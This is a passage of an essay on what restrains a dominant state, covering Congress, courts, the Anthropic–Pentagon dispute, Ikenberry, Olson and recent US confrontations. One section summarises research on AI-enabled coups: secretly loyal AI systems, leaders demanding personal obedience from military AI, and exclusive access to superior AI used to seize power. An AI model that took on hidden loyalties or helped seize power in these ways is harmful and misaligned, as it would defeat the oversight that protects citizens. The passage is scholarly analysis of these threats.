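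Most of the objections senators raised were about Americans. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race, wanted the war to end quickly "so that we can lower gas prices", though he voted against the resolution. Thom Tillis, a Republican who voted for it, complained that the administration wasn't keeping Congress informed. Some politicians did object to the harm to Iranians. Representative Thomas Massie, for example, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth that cited civilian casualties. But whether Congress would stop the bombing depended heavily on domestic concerns such as the price of petrol in Ohio.

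### The tariff ruling

Domestic institutions were more effective against Trump's tariffs. In 2025 he imposed them on most of the world under a 1977 law that lets a president regulate imports in a national emergency. He used the same law to raise tariffs on Brazil, partly because it was prosecuting his ally Jair Bolsonaro, its former president. Several American businesses sued, including Learning Resources, which makes educational toys.

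On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the law did not authorize tariffs. Trump criticized the judges but stopped collecting the tariffs. On the day of the ruling, he announced a new 10 percent tariff on imports from almost everywhere, under a 1974 law that allows such tariffs for up to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling took away his power to impose tariffs of any size for as long as he liked, but he could still impose them in slower and more limited ways.

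A toy company helped make the United States give up that power, which Brazil had not been able to do. The plaintiffs could show a judge exactly how much money they had lost, whereas American courts usually avoid deciding whether a war is legal. But the government owed refunds, worth well over $100 billion, to the importers who had paid the tariffs, and a Brazilian furniture maker that had lost its American customers had no claim to them.

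### A supplier that refused

A government also needs products from private companies, which gives those companies a chance to set conditions. The AI company Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military under contracts that prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted these limits relaxed, and Anthropic refused.

On February 27, 2026, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave those already using it six months to phase it out, according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026).

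Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended them in March and, on August 27, permanently barred the government from enforcing them. She found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. In her view, officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticizing them and had no real reason to think it would sabotage its model.

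A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. The law lets an agency exclude a product if someone might "sabotage" it or otherwise manipulate how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and that a dispute had arisen over its use in a military operation abroad. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would work when needed. He also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulating AI.

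Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about hidden tampering and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). This seems the more natural reading of a law about sabotage, although it is easy to understand the majority's practical worry that a commander could discover during a battle that a contractor's restrictions prevent him from using the software as he needs to.

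On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation that the appeals court upheld remains in force.

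The case shows that a supplier can take a dominant state to court and win at least part of the argument. It is less clear that suppliers can control how such a state uses AI. The Pentagon had alternatives, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with it within a day of Hegseth's statement. The limit on surveillance protected only people in the United States, though the limit on autonomous weapons could have protected people abroad. Anthropic is also unelected, and a company that could decide which wars its customers fought would itself need someone to hold it to account.

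### When a government needs fewer people

The domestic checks all depend on a government needing people who might refuse to cooperate. William III needed Parliament to approve taxes, and James II fell partly because his officers deserted. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, a government could lose much of its reason to keep them content.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the most sudden version of this danger. Anyone who seizes power has always needed many helpers, who may refuse. The paper describes three ways AI could remove this obstacle. A head of state could insist that military and government AI systems obey him personally, and then use them in place of people who would have refused. Someone could secretly train AI systems to be loyal to him, and other people could then deploy them, believing they were neutral.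 Or a few people could have exclusive access to much more capable AI than anyone else, and use it to plan, persuade and hack their way into power.

A human army is hard to turn against its own country partly because soldiers decide separately whether to obey. If each of 100 soldiers independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. A hundred copies of one AI model are likely to make the same choice. If they do, and the model has a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that no copy refuses is 95 percent.

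Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without a coup. They argue that states serve citizens partly because of votes and laws, and partly because states depend on citizens' work, taxes and cooperation. As AI takes over the work, states depend less on citizens, and votes and laws may constrain them less too. Companies that earn money from AI could gain influence over legislators, who might then pass laws that help AI replace people faster, and each step could look sensible to those taking it.

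Suppose a government raises $5 trillion a year, 80 percent of it from people's wages and spending. If a fifth of those people stop working in protest, it loses about $800 billion. If AI companies come to provide 90 percent of the revenue, the same protest costs it only $100 billion, which it might be able to wait out.

### Law, dispersed control and votes

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend making AI systems obey the law even when a president tells them not to, and having outsiders check them for hidden loyalties. A well-trained model might be a better safeguard than a frightened lieutenant, since it has no career or family to protect, and its copies would all refuse together. But somebody has to decide how to train it and what counts as illegal. The ruling against Anthropic is a bad sign, because the judges treated a model's refusals as part of the case for excluding it. Congress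 could fix this by requiring military AI to refuse clearly unlawful orders, so that no supplier would have to insist on it alone.

Another answer is to spread control over AI among more people. If legislators, courts and inspectors had systems as capable as the president's, they could examine his plans as quickly as he made them. Having several AI companies also makes it harder for any one of them to seize power. But it weakens each company's ability to refuse the government, which can buy from a competitor. Spreading control would probably restrain the government more if some decisions needed the agreement of several bodies, as when two officers must turn their keys to launch a missile.

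Voters may also keep more power than Kulveit and colleagues fear. Retired people do little paid work and don't fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway's government earns a great deal from oil and gas and is still one of the most democratic in the world. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that citizens who secure their rights early can keep them when the state needs their money less. This is fairly encouraging, but Norway still needs its people to staff its ministries and army, and no constitution has yet been tested in a country that doesn't.

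Even if all these safeguards worked for citizens, foreigners could lose the protection they get incidentally from citizens' reluctance to fight. Kant expected citizens to resist wars because they would have to fight them. By late September 2026, 18 American service members had died in the war with Iran and some 50,000 were deployed in the region. If machines did the fighting and the war put little burden on voters, many would have no selfish reason to object.

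## The reply from long-run self-interest

A government may treat foreigners well, even if neither it nor its voters care about them, because it expects to need them later. When the Melians made this argument, the Athenian envoys answered that they would accept the risk of their empire falling. Several modern theorists think a sensible dominant state would not take that risk.

### Ikenberry's bargain

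The best-known version comes from the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry. In *After Victory* (2000), he considers a state that has just won a major war and is suddenly far stronger than all the others. It can dominate them, withdraw and leave them to their disputes, or try to turn its advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

To get that order, the leader has to reassure weaker states that it won't dominate or desert them. It does this by accepting rules and joint institutions that limit what it can do. In return, the weaker states cooperate now instead of resisting, or waiting for the leader to weaken and then demanding better terms. Ikenberry compares the result to a constitution, which limits "the returns to power". People who lose an election accept defeat partly because the winners can't use their victory to shut them out for good.

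Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, argues that after 1945 the United States gave its European and Asian partners military protection and access to its markets in return for diplomatic and practical support. It also agreed to consult them and follow shared rules, and in return they accepted its leadership. Because American politics is fairly open, foreign governments could see decisions coming and lobby against them. Ikenberry thinks this openness makes a democracy's promises easier to believe. Britain had tried to build binding institutions after defeating Napoleon, but its partners were mostly autocracies, and Russia's policy changed with the moods of Tsar Alexander I.

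The leader also gains protection for when it is weaker, because rules it writes at the height of its power may outlast that power. In Democracy's *A World of Our Making*, Ikenberry likens the United States to an owner who takes a company public and remains a major shareholder. The UN Security Council is probably the best example of this protection. Britain and France got permanent seats with a veto in 1945. They have since lost their empires, and Germany and Japan have larger economies, but nobody can take the veto from them, because any change to the UN Charter needs the consent of all five permanent members.

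How much a leading state gives up depends on what it wants. The United States hoped to unite Western Europe, keep communists out of power there and support centrist governments. It couldn't do this by force, so it accepted NATO's joint arrangements. In East Asia it was more dominant and wanted less, so it signed separate treaties with Japan, South Korea and others that left it freer to act. Even in Europe, Ikenberry concedes, "the actual restraints on American policy were minimal".

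Long-run self-interest gives a powerful state even less reason for restraint toward states with little to offer it. Glaser (2019) points out that the idea of a liberal order focuses on how members treat one another and neglects their relations with nonmembers. In 1954, the United States negotiated with its allies over how to rearm West Germany, while the CIA helped overthrow Guatemala's government.

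### Whether the leader can walk out

Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's history but doubted that institutions could limit a dominant state. He argued that an institution that depends on the strong state can discipline weaker members but not its patron, while an independent one lacks the power to constrain that state. On this view, the Security Council could not have made the United States obey the Nicaragua judgment, whatever the Charter said. Schweller thought other democracies had not united against the United States because they trusted its intentions, and that this trust led to NATO and similar bodies rather than resulting from them.

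Jervis, Nau and Schweller debated the point in *Institutionalized Disagreement*, an exchange of letters from 2002. Robert Jervis agreed that institutions are too weak to stop a major power once its leaders have decided to break the rules. But he thought institutions could influence leaders' goals, and the means available to them, long before that moment. The British, German and American armed forces disliked chemical weapons and neglected them between the wars, which made them less attractive to leaders during the Second World War. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, partly because NATO met many of its needs for security and status. Past commitments influenced even Soviet leaders. In 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the Communist Party's chief ideologist, argued against sending troops into Poland because the Soviet Union had done so much work for peace that it could no longer change its position.

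These examples are good evidence that institutions and past commitments matter, but only part of the first example concerns today's leading state, the United States. Jervis admitted that the power and isolation of the United States let it resist much of this influence, and that this made Schweller's argument more convincing than Ikenberry's.

Henry Nau made a different criticism, noting that on Ikenberry's own account, leaders build binding institutions when they are much stronger than others and the states involved are democracies. If so, power and the type of government explain the restraint, and the institutions add little to the explanation. Nau argued that democracies feel safe with one another because they share standards for when force is legitimate. He thought Schweller had conceded this by appealing to America's benign intentions.

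Schweller replied that he had no idea how to determine a country's identity or how it shaped policy. The United States was a liberal democracy both before 1934, when it had high tariffs, and after 1945, when it promoted free trade. He also did not think the United States looked very restrained, since it had hurried to enlarge NATO and had sent troops to Haiti, Somalia and the Balkans.

Nau's explanation fits relations between the United States and Western Europe well, but it leaves out anyone who doesn't share the dominant state's values. It also fails if those values change, in which case, he wrote, "all bets are off". Speakers voiced that worry at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Trachtenberg (2025) reports in *The Rules-Based International Order* that Vice President Vance told European leaders he was more worried about their retreat from shared values than about Russia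 or China. Two days later the conference's chairman, Christoph Heusgen, said he feared that their common values were no longer so common, and broke down in tears.

Schweller had proposed a test. If Jervis was right about habit and learning, states should break the rules less often over time, even as the leading state declines. Realists would expect them to break the rules more often. The record since then supports Schweller on the leader's behaviour. As China caught up, the United States disabled the WTO's appeals body and imposed tariffs on most of the world. In *Reflections on After Victory* (2019), Ikenberry called the first Trump administration's policy a "radical assault" on the postwar order. But in 2020 the European Union, China and other WTO members set up a substitute for the appeals body to keep settling disputes among themselves, so Jervis may have been right about states other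 than the leader.

Trachtenberg doubts that there was much of a bargain. He argues that the United States did not set out to build a liberal order in the 1940s, and that institutions mattered much less than their admirers say. In his view, peace depended on an understanding with the Soviet Union, which rested on respect for Soviet power and interests. If he is right, the best evidence for Ikenberry's theory is partly evidence for balancing.

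Schweller's objection also weakens the leading state's reason for accepting limits. If institutions can't restrain today's strongest state, they probably can't restrain its successor either, so rules written now would do little to protect today's leader later. Britain and France have kept their vetoes as their power has declined, which suggests that this goes too far. But neither has cast a veto since 1989, and they might have more trouble keeping the privilege if they regularly used it to block stronger states.

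### A repeated exchange

Even without binding institutions, a state may hold back because others will stop cooperating if it doesn't. A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when this works. Let *G* be what the state gains from a single abuse. From the following year, others withdraw cooperation that was worth *v* a year to it. Let *d* be the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives next year. The first year's loss counts as *dv*, the second year's as *d*²*v*, and so on. If the withdrawal lasts forever, the losses add up to *dv*/(1 − *d*), and restraint pays if

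*dv*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *G*.

The gas field from the earlier examples is worth $10 billion. If *d* is 0.9 and other countries would withdraw cooperation worth $2 billion a year, the state stands to lose $18 billion by taking the field, so it leaves the field alone. If they can withdraw only $0.5 billion a year, it stands to lose $4.5 billion and takes the field. The break-even point is about $1.1 billion a year.

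Restraint in the first case depends on the state looking far ahead and other countries keeping up their refusal for years. A president with three years left in office who ignored everything after that would count a loss of only $4.9 billion and seize the field. If other countries ended their refusal after five years, the state would lose $7.4 billion, which is still too little to deter it. They would have to keep it up for eight years for the seizure to cost the state more than it gained.

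Other states might not want to punish the dominant state, because refusing to cooperate with it usually hurts them too. Suppose refusing costs them $3 billion a year and the dominant state $2 billion. Once the dominant state has seized a gas field, punishing it won't get the field back, and the other states would be better off resuming business. If the dominant state foresees this, it has no reason to take their threat seriously.

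Brooks and Wohlforth explain how defenders of American unilateralism used this kind of reasoning. The United States often loses least when cooperation breaks down, which gives it a bargaining advantage: it can announce that it will act alone and expect others to follow. When President George H. W. Bush said in 1990 that Iraq's conquest of Kuwait would not stand, many countries joined him. His son took a similarly firm position on Iraq in 2003 and got much less help. Institutionalists, who stress the benefits of cooperating through shared rules, can explain the difference by saying that the father had shown more respect for those rules. Brooks and Wohlforth found that the evidence from case studies was mixed, and that nobody had a good theory of how much bargaining power the United States had.

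### One reputation or many

Institutionalists add that other countries may stop trusting a rule-breaker even if they don't set out to punish it. On this view, a government that ignores the Security Council will also find it harder to negotiate about trade, because its partners will expect it to break its word there too. If so, even a small abuse could seriously harm the government's interests.

Brooks and Wohlforth think this reply assumes too much. They rely on work by George Downs and Michael Jones, who argue that a state has several reputations, each attached to a particular agreement or type of issue. A man who is always late for dinner may still repay his debts, and a bank that knows he does will lend to him. Downs and Jones found almost no cases in which a state that broke an agreement in one area lost its reputation in all the others.

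In the model, the state's choice depends on how far the damage to its reputation spreads. Suppose the $2 billion of yearly cooperation is split equally among trade, intelligence, military bases and finance. If one abuse damages the state's reputation in all four areas, it loses $18 billion, so it leaves the gas field alone. If the damage stays within one area, *v* is only $0.5 billion and the state takes the field.

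Governments often keep a disagreement on one issue from disrupting cooperation on others. In February 2003, Germany was opposing American plans for Iraq at the Security Council when it and the Netherlands took joint command of the international peacekeeping force in Kabul. Britain reportedly stopped sharing intelligence about drug boats with the United States in 2025, but it did not end the two countries' wider intelligence partnership.

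Still, Brooks and Wohlforth's evidence shows only that a bad reputation doesn't spread automatically. Whether it spreads probably depends on what others learn from the breach. A government that breaks a fishing treaty because its own fishermen are going bankrupt tells its allies little about whether it would defend them. They have more reason to doubt that it would if the government says it keeps agreements only while they suit it.

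### Insurance against decline

The model so far assumes that the state stays on top. Suppose instead that each year it has a probability *h* of losing its position, and that it then suffers a single loss *L* because of how it treated others. It might fall next year, or survive that year and fall in the one after, and so on. Adding up these possibilities, the expected cost of the abuse is

*hdL*/(1 − *d*(1 − *h*)).

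Let *L* be $40 billion and *d* 0.9 as before. If the state has a 5 percent chance of falling each year, the expected cost is about $12.4 billion, which is enough by itself to deter it from taking the $10 billion gas field. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected cost drops to about $3.3 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion from the weaker form of withdrawn cooperation brings the total to only $7.8 billion, so the state takes the field.

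If *h* is zero, the expected loss is zero however large *L* is. A state that is sure of keeping its lead therefore has no reason to insure against losing it. Ikenberry accepted this in 2005, when he wrote that American officials would have an incentive to cut their commitments to shared rules only if they thought their dominance would last forever. Leaders act on what they believe, so even a mistaken belief that AI had made their lead permanent would remove the motive to insure.

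Recent American policy suggests that a government may also neglect the insurance even when it expects to need it. In January 2025 Marco Rubio, Trump's secretary of state, said that a world with a single great power had been an anomaly and that a world with several was bound to return. The administration nevertheless began leaving the World Health Organization and soon raised tariffs on imports from nearly every country. It may have cared little about what happened after it left office, or it may have thought that the existing rules helped China more than the United States. A state that expects to decline may also be tempted to take what it can while it is still strong.

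The insurance argument works only if a fallen state's treatment depends on how it behaved. Athens is a useful case because it did fall. The historian Xenophon writes that when news arrived in 405 BC that Sparta had destroyed the Athenian fleet, nobody in the city slept, because people expected to suffer what they had done to Melos and other places. Corinth and Thebes wanted to destroy Athens. Sparta refused, saying it would not enslave a city that had served Greece so well against the Persians.

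So people remembered what Athens had done, both good and bad, and its earlier services may have saved it. But Sparta probably also wanted to keep Athens as a counterweight to Thebes. A declining power can't be sure that its successor will care about justice. If the successor would treat it the same way however it had behaved, *L* is zero.

Fear of revenge can also make a state more brutal. A ruler who has already wronged people may decide it is safer to kill them all. When the Athenians killed the men of Melos, they removed most of those who might have sought revenge. But some Melians survived, and the Spartan commander Lysander found them and gave them back their island.

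### The stationary bandit

A state may also spare people because it profits from them. The economist Mancur Olson developed this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) after reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. One warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also fought off bandits, including the large army of a man known as White Wolf. Most people there seem to have preferred Feng to the bandits, and Olson wanted to know why anyone would prefer a thief who stayed and kept taxing them to one who robbed them and left.

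Olson argues that a roving bandit takes everything he finds because another bandit would take whatever he left. People then have little reason to plant crops or keep animals. A bandit who settles down and drives out his rivals does better by taking a regular share and leaving people enough to make work worthwhile. He also gains by protecting them and building roads, since he collects part of whatever they produce. Olson calls this stake in their output an "encompassing interest". A ruler who gets a third of any increase in national income will keep spending on public works until the last dollar adds only three dollars to that income.

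This isn't accountability, because Feng's subjects could not judge him by any standard or penalize him for breaching one. Olson compares such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle because he intends to sell them for beef. The cattle have no claim on him. Olson expects the ruler to raise taxes until any further increase would reduce his revenue, and to spend much of the money on armies, prestige and conquest.

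The protection also depends on how long the ruler expects to stay in power. A mill might sell for $1,000 and yield $100 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to stay twenty years will leave it with its owner, because he will collect $2,000, ignoring interest. If he expects to be gone in five, he will confiscate it.

Foreigners are in a weaker position than Feng's subjects because a dominant state usually gets a much smaller share of what they produce. Suppose it receives, through trade and investment, two cents of each dollar a foreign country earns. By Olson's logic, it would spend a dollar on that country's safety only if this raised the country's income by at least $50. It would also adopt a policy that earned it $1 and cost the country $40, because its share of the loss would be only 80 cents. If it received nothing, it would have no economic reason to avoid harming the country, however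 great the harm. The United States is close to this position with the fishermen of Trinidad, who add almost nothing to its income.

Being unprofitable can occasionally protect people. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough to pay for guarding him. But people who aren't worth exploiting may still be in the way. In the early nineteenth century, the Sutherland estate in northern Scotland evicted thousands of tenants who were still growing crops and paying rent, to make room for sheep farmers who paid higher rents.

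### What a completely dominant state might still want

A state strong enough to take whatever it liked might still want some things that are hard to get by force. It could also gain from trade, even with people who were worse at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because he frees her time for surgery. This shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose trade with a small country is worth $1 billion a year to the dominant state, and the country's copper would be worth $5 billion a year. If taking the copper ends the trade, the state still gains by taking it if the occupation costs less than $4 billion a year.

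A dominant state would also want accurate information, which frightened people tend not to supply. In 1958, Chinese officials who were afraid of disappointing Mao Zedong reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes. The real figure was about 200 million. The government took grain from the villages on the basis of such reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. A dominant state that terrified everyone abroad could make similar mistakes about epidemics or failing dams. This is a decent reason to let foreigners speak safely, but it doesn't require the state to act on their complaints. The state could also get some information without relying on what people report, for example by using satellites to measure harvests.

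A state that faces no countervailing power might still govern by rules because it wants stability. Ikenberry argues that shared rules are more efficient than separate deals, because even a state that wins nearly every negotiation has to spend time and effort on each one. During the occupation of Iraq, the United States could not rely on NATO's obligations and had to persuade its partners one by one to keep their troops there. Predictable rules also help outsiders, since a farmer can plan around a known tax. But an empire can announce its taxes clearly, collect them fairly and still set them at 90 percent. If force became very easy to use, the state might not govern by rules at all.

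Leaders of a state that lacked nothing material might still want esteem. Pharaohs and kings spent fortunes to be admired, usually at their subjects' expense. In *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel describes a master who forces another person to recognize his superiority but isn't satisfied, because the recognition comes from someone he doesn't regard as an equal and who had no choice about giving it. Praise is worth more from people who could safely have withheld it. A state that wanted such praise would have to leave others free to criticize it, and behave well enough that they did not want to. The desire for freely given praise is probably the most attractive of the remaining motives, but many rulers have been content with flattery, and others have cared only about what their own people thought.

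Finally, no state can be certain about its future. It might split in a civil war or lose its advantage to an unforeseen invention, and a leader can lose office while the state remains supreme. So *h* is never quite zero. But with *h* at one in a thousand and *d* at 0.9, a state would need to fear a loss of about $1.1 trillion before it gave up the $10 billion gas field. If it cared much more about the future, with *d* at 0.99, a loss of about $111 billion would be enough. But it would then have to value a dollar due in seventy years at about half of one today, and few governments plan that far ahead.

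## Whether restraint has followed the leverage of others

If realists are right, a dominant state holds back where others can hurt it and does as it likes elsewhere. A rough test is to take cases in which the state's aim is fairly clear, work out what others could withhold from it or inflict on it, and see whether it went ahead.

When a state leaves alone a country from which it wants nothing, we learn very little, because every theory can explain that. Two kinds of case count against the realist view: a state gives up something valuable when nobody could punish it for keeping it, as Britain did with the slave trade, or it presses on when the penalty clearly exceeds the gain. The reply from norms is less plausible if the same leaders respect a rule when dealing with strong countries and break it when dealing with weak ones. The reply from long-run interests is less plausible if leaders retreat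 only once they are already losing, since a government that follows those interests ought to hold back before the harm arrives. The role of domestic institutions is the hardest to test, because foreigners often put pressure on a government by upsetting its voters, and if it then retreats, either the foreign pressure or the voters could explain it.

### The nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. This is probably the nearest any state has come to unchecked power, because it could bomb a rival's cities without risking nuclear retaliation. It had shown that it could do so by destroying two Japanese cities, but it made no further nuclear attacks during those four years.

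The United States had only 9 atomic bombs at the end of 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948, according to The Past's *The ultimate arms race*. In September 1945, air force planners had asked for at least 123, and ideally 466. Each bomb needed its own B-29 to carry it, Norris writes in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, and in early 1947 none of the bombs was assembled. Very few Americans knew this. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). Stalin may have known more about the arsenal's size than most of Congress, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs had told Soviet agents how fast the Americans could make bomb material.

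Some people wanted to use the advantage before it disappeared. *Historical Trends on Preemption* lists Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those whose reasoning pointed towards preventive war, an attack on the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb. In April 1948 Churchill, then in opposition, told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and raze their cities if they refused. The idea was widespread in the American military, but Gentile writes that leaders were often cryptic about it because Americans thought their country should never strike first. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF discussion of his work, Trachtenberg thinks the impulse to preventive war was much stronger than many scholars believe.

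The American government also offered to give up its atomic monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a country that cheated. The Soviets wanted everyone to ban and destroy the weapons first and set up controls afterwards. In December the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never adopted.

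The offer was remarkable, but the United States would have given up little at first. The Soviets would have had to admit inspectors and stop their own programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, only the Americans would have known from experience how to build one. A state that wanted to keep its lead for as long as possible might have made a similar offer.

One explanation for why the United States didn't attack is that it might not have won. The historian Holloway recounts that a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths, but thought the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. The threat of such a response gave the Soviets a good deal of countervailing power.

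Americans were also tired of war. Their armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to 1.6 million by mid-1947, and in January 1946 soldiers in Manila and elsewhere protested to be sent home sooner. Few politicians would have wanted to call troops back for an invasion of Russia.

Moral objection is harder to separate from these practical worries, but events after the monopoly ended help somewhat. By the summer of 1950 the arsenal had grown to 299 bombs, while the Soviets had only a handful and no good way to deliver them to America. If the shortage of bombs had been the main obstacle, the temptation to attack should have increased. Calls for preventive war did get louder, but the government rejected them more openly. The air force suspended a general who had advocated preventive war, and Truman called it a weapon of dictators. This suggests that scruples were part of the reason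 for restraint. But the Soviet army was still in Germany and much of the American army was in Korea, so a prudent leader with no scruples might also have rejected preventive war.

The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than Truman had hoped. He expected a great geopolitical advantage from the bomb and did not foresee how strongly Stalin would react, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, though none of them could carry atomic bombs, and supplied the city by air for almost a year.

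Better evidence about unopposed power comes from countries with no Soviet army to protect them. In July 1946 the United States gave the Philippines independence, as Congress had promised in 1934, though it kept military bases and trade privileges there. That December it offered Denmark $100 million in gold for Greenland. Denmark refused, and in 1951 the two governments signed an agreement that let the American military operate almost freely on the island, according to Brookings' *What follows President Trump’s decision to step back* (2026).

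The United States had been rougher with Denmark a generation earlier. When Denmark hesitated to sell its Caribbean islands during the First World War, the secretary of state, Robert Lansing, threatened to occupy them, and Denmark sold them for $25 million. By 1946 the United States was far more powerful and Denmark was not, so Danish leverage can't explain the gentler treatment. But the United States gave up very little by being gentler, because its troops had been in Greenland since 1941 and stayed even though Denmark asked them to leave.

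### Tariffs and the bond market

Recent confrontations allow a closer comparison because several happened under the same president. On April 2, 2025, Trump announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on imports from nearly every country, and up to 50 percent on some. He wanted to shrink the trade deficit, raise revenue and make other governments negotiate.

Investors could not block the tariffs, but they could sell American assets. Share prices fell about 12 percent in four trading days. Investors usually buy government bonds when shares fall, but this time they sold those too, and the interest rate on ten-year bonds rose from about 4 percent to about 4.5 percent. The government had to refinance roughly $9 trillion of debt that year. Paying an extra half percentage point on all of it would have added about $45 billion to its annual interest bill.

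The higher tariffs took effect just after midnight on April 9. About thirteen hours later, Trump suspended most of them for 90 days. He told reporters that he had been watching the bond market and that people "were getting a little queasy". His officials said the plan had always been to get other countries to negotiate, and that more than 75 had asked to talk. Both accounts may be partly true, but the aim of starting negotiations doesn't easily explain on its own why he let the tariffs take effect and then suspended most of them the same day.

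Retaliation by other governments seems to have mattered less than pressure from investors. When Trump announced the pause, he raised the tariff on China, which had retaliated, to 125 percent. Lesotho, a poor country in southern Africa that makes jeans for American shops, faced a 50 percent tariff and could do nothing to the United States, but it got the same pause as Germany. Investors protected Lesotho unintentionally and only partly, because the 10 percent tariff stayed and dozens of countries faced higher rates again in August, when markets were calmer.

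### China's magnets

China had a better way to retaliate than tariffs because it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for car motors, missiles and wind turbines. On April 4, 2025, it began requiring licences to export seven of them, and shipments dropped. On May 12, the two governments agreed to cut American tariffs on Chinese goods from 145 to 30 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods from 125 to 10 percent.

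China was slow to issue the licences, and that month Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week because it was short of magnets. The United States held back chip-design software and aircraft parts in return. In June the two sides agreed to resume deliveries.

In October, after the United States extended its export blacklists to the subsidiaries of listed companies, China announced much broader controls, which covered even some foreign products containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, and American share prices fell nearly 3 percent in a day. But at the end of the month he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea, and both sides backed down for a year. China suspended the new controls, and the United States suspended the blacklist rule and halved one of its tariffs.

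This fits the realist view well. China could stop American factories, and it got the United States to suspend measures already adopted, which criticism had not achieved. But such leverage tends to weaken with use. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in the company that runs America's only working rare-earth mine. Replacing Chinese supplies will take years, but the shortage gave Washington a strong reason to start.

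### Caracas and Nuuk

On January 3, 2026, American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized Maduro and his wife, and flew them to New York to face drug charges. Trump wanted Maduro gone and American companies back in Venezuela's oil industry. Venezuela could not strike the United States and produced only about 1 percent of the world's oil. Its friends Russia and China condemned the raid and did little else. The operation killed dozens of people, including 32 Cubans by their government's count, but no Americans. Share prices in New York rose on the next trading day.

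The United States stopped short of occupying Venezuela. It left Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, in charge and dealt with her over oil. Governing nearly 30 million people by force would have been expensive and bloody, which gave Venezuelans a little leverage, though not enough to prevent the raid.

Trump then turned to Greenland. He wanted to own the island and would not rule out taking it by force. On January 17 he threatened tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries unless they negotiated a transfer. The tariffs would start at 10 percent in February and rise to 25 percent in June, according to *Trump seems to be changing his mind on Greenland* by Boak, Weissert and Madhani (2026). On January 20, the first trading day after the threat, American share prices fell about 2 percent.

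The next day Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the United States would be "frankly unstoppable" if it used force, but that he wouldn't use it. Later that day, after meeting NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariffs too and announced a framework for a future deal on Arctic security. Share prices recovered some of their losses.

People disagree about why he backed down. According to Brookings, the prospect of European economic retaliation and the fall in the stock market probably persuaded him, and coordinated opposition can constrain him when markets are also falling. The timing suggests, though, that his two retreats had somewhat different causes. American share prices reached record highs during the two weeks he talked about using force, and fell only when he threatened tariffs. So the markets explain the end of the tariff threat much better than they explain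 his promise not to invade.

European leaders also discussed the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law that lets the EU restrict trade, investment and access to public contracts when another country tries to force a policy change through economic pressure. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted to use it, but the EU had never done so, and the procedure can take months because the European Commission has to investigate before member governments vote. Tariffs on €93 billion of American goods were a more immediate threat. The EU had suspended them the previous summer and could bring them back in early February. If the Anti-Coercion Instrument influenced Trump, it did so as a threat of harsher measures later.

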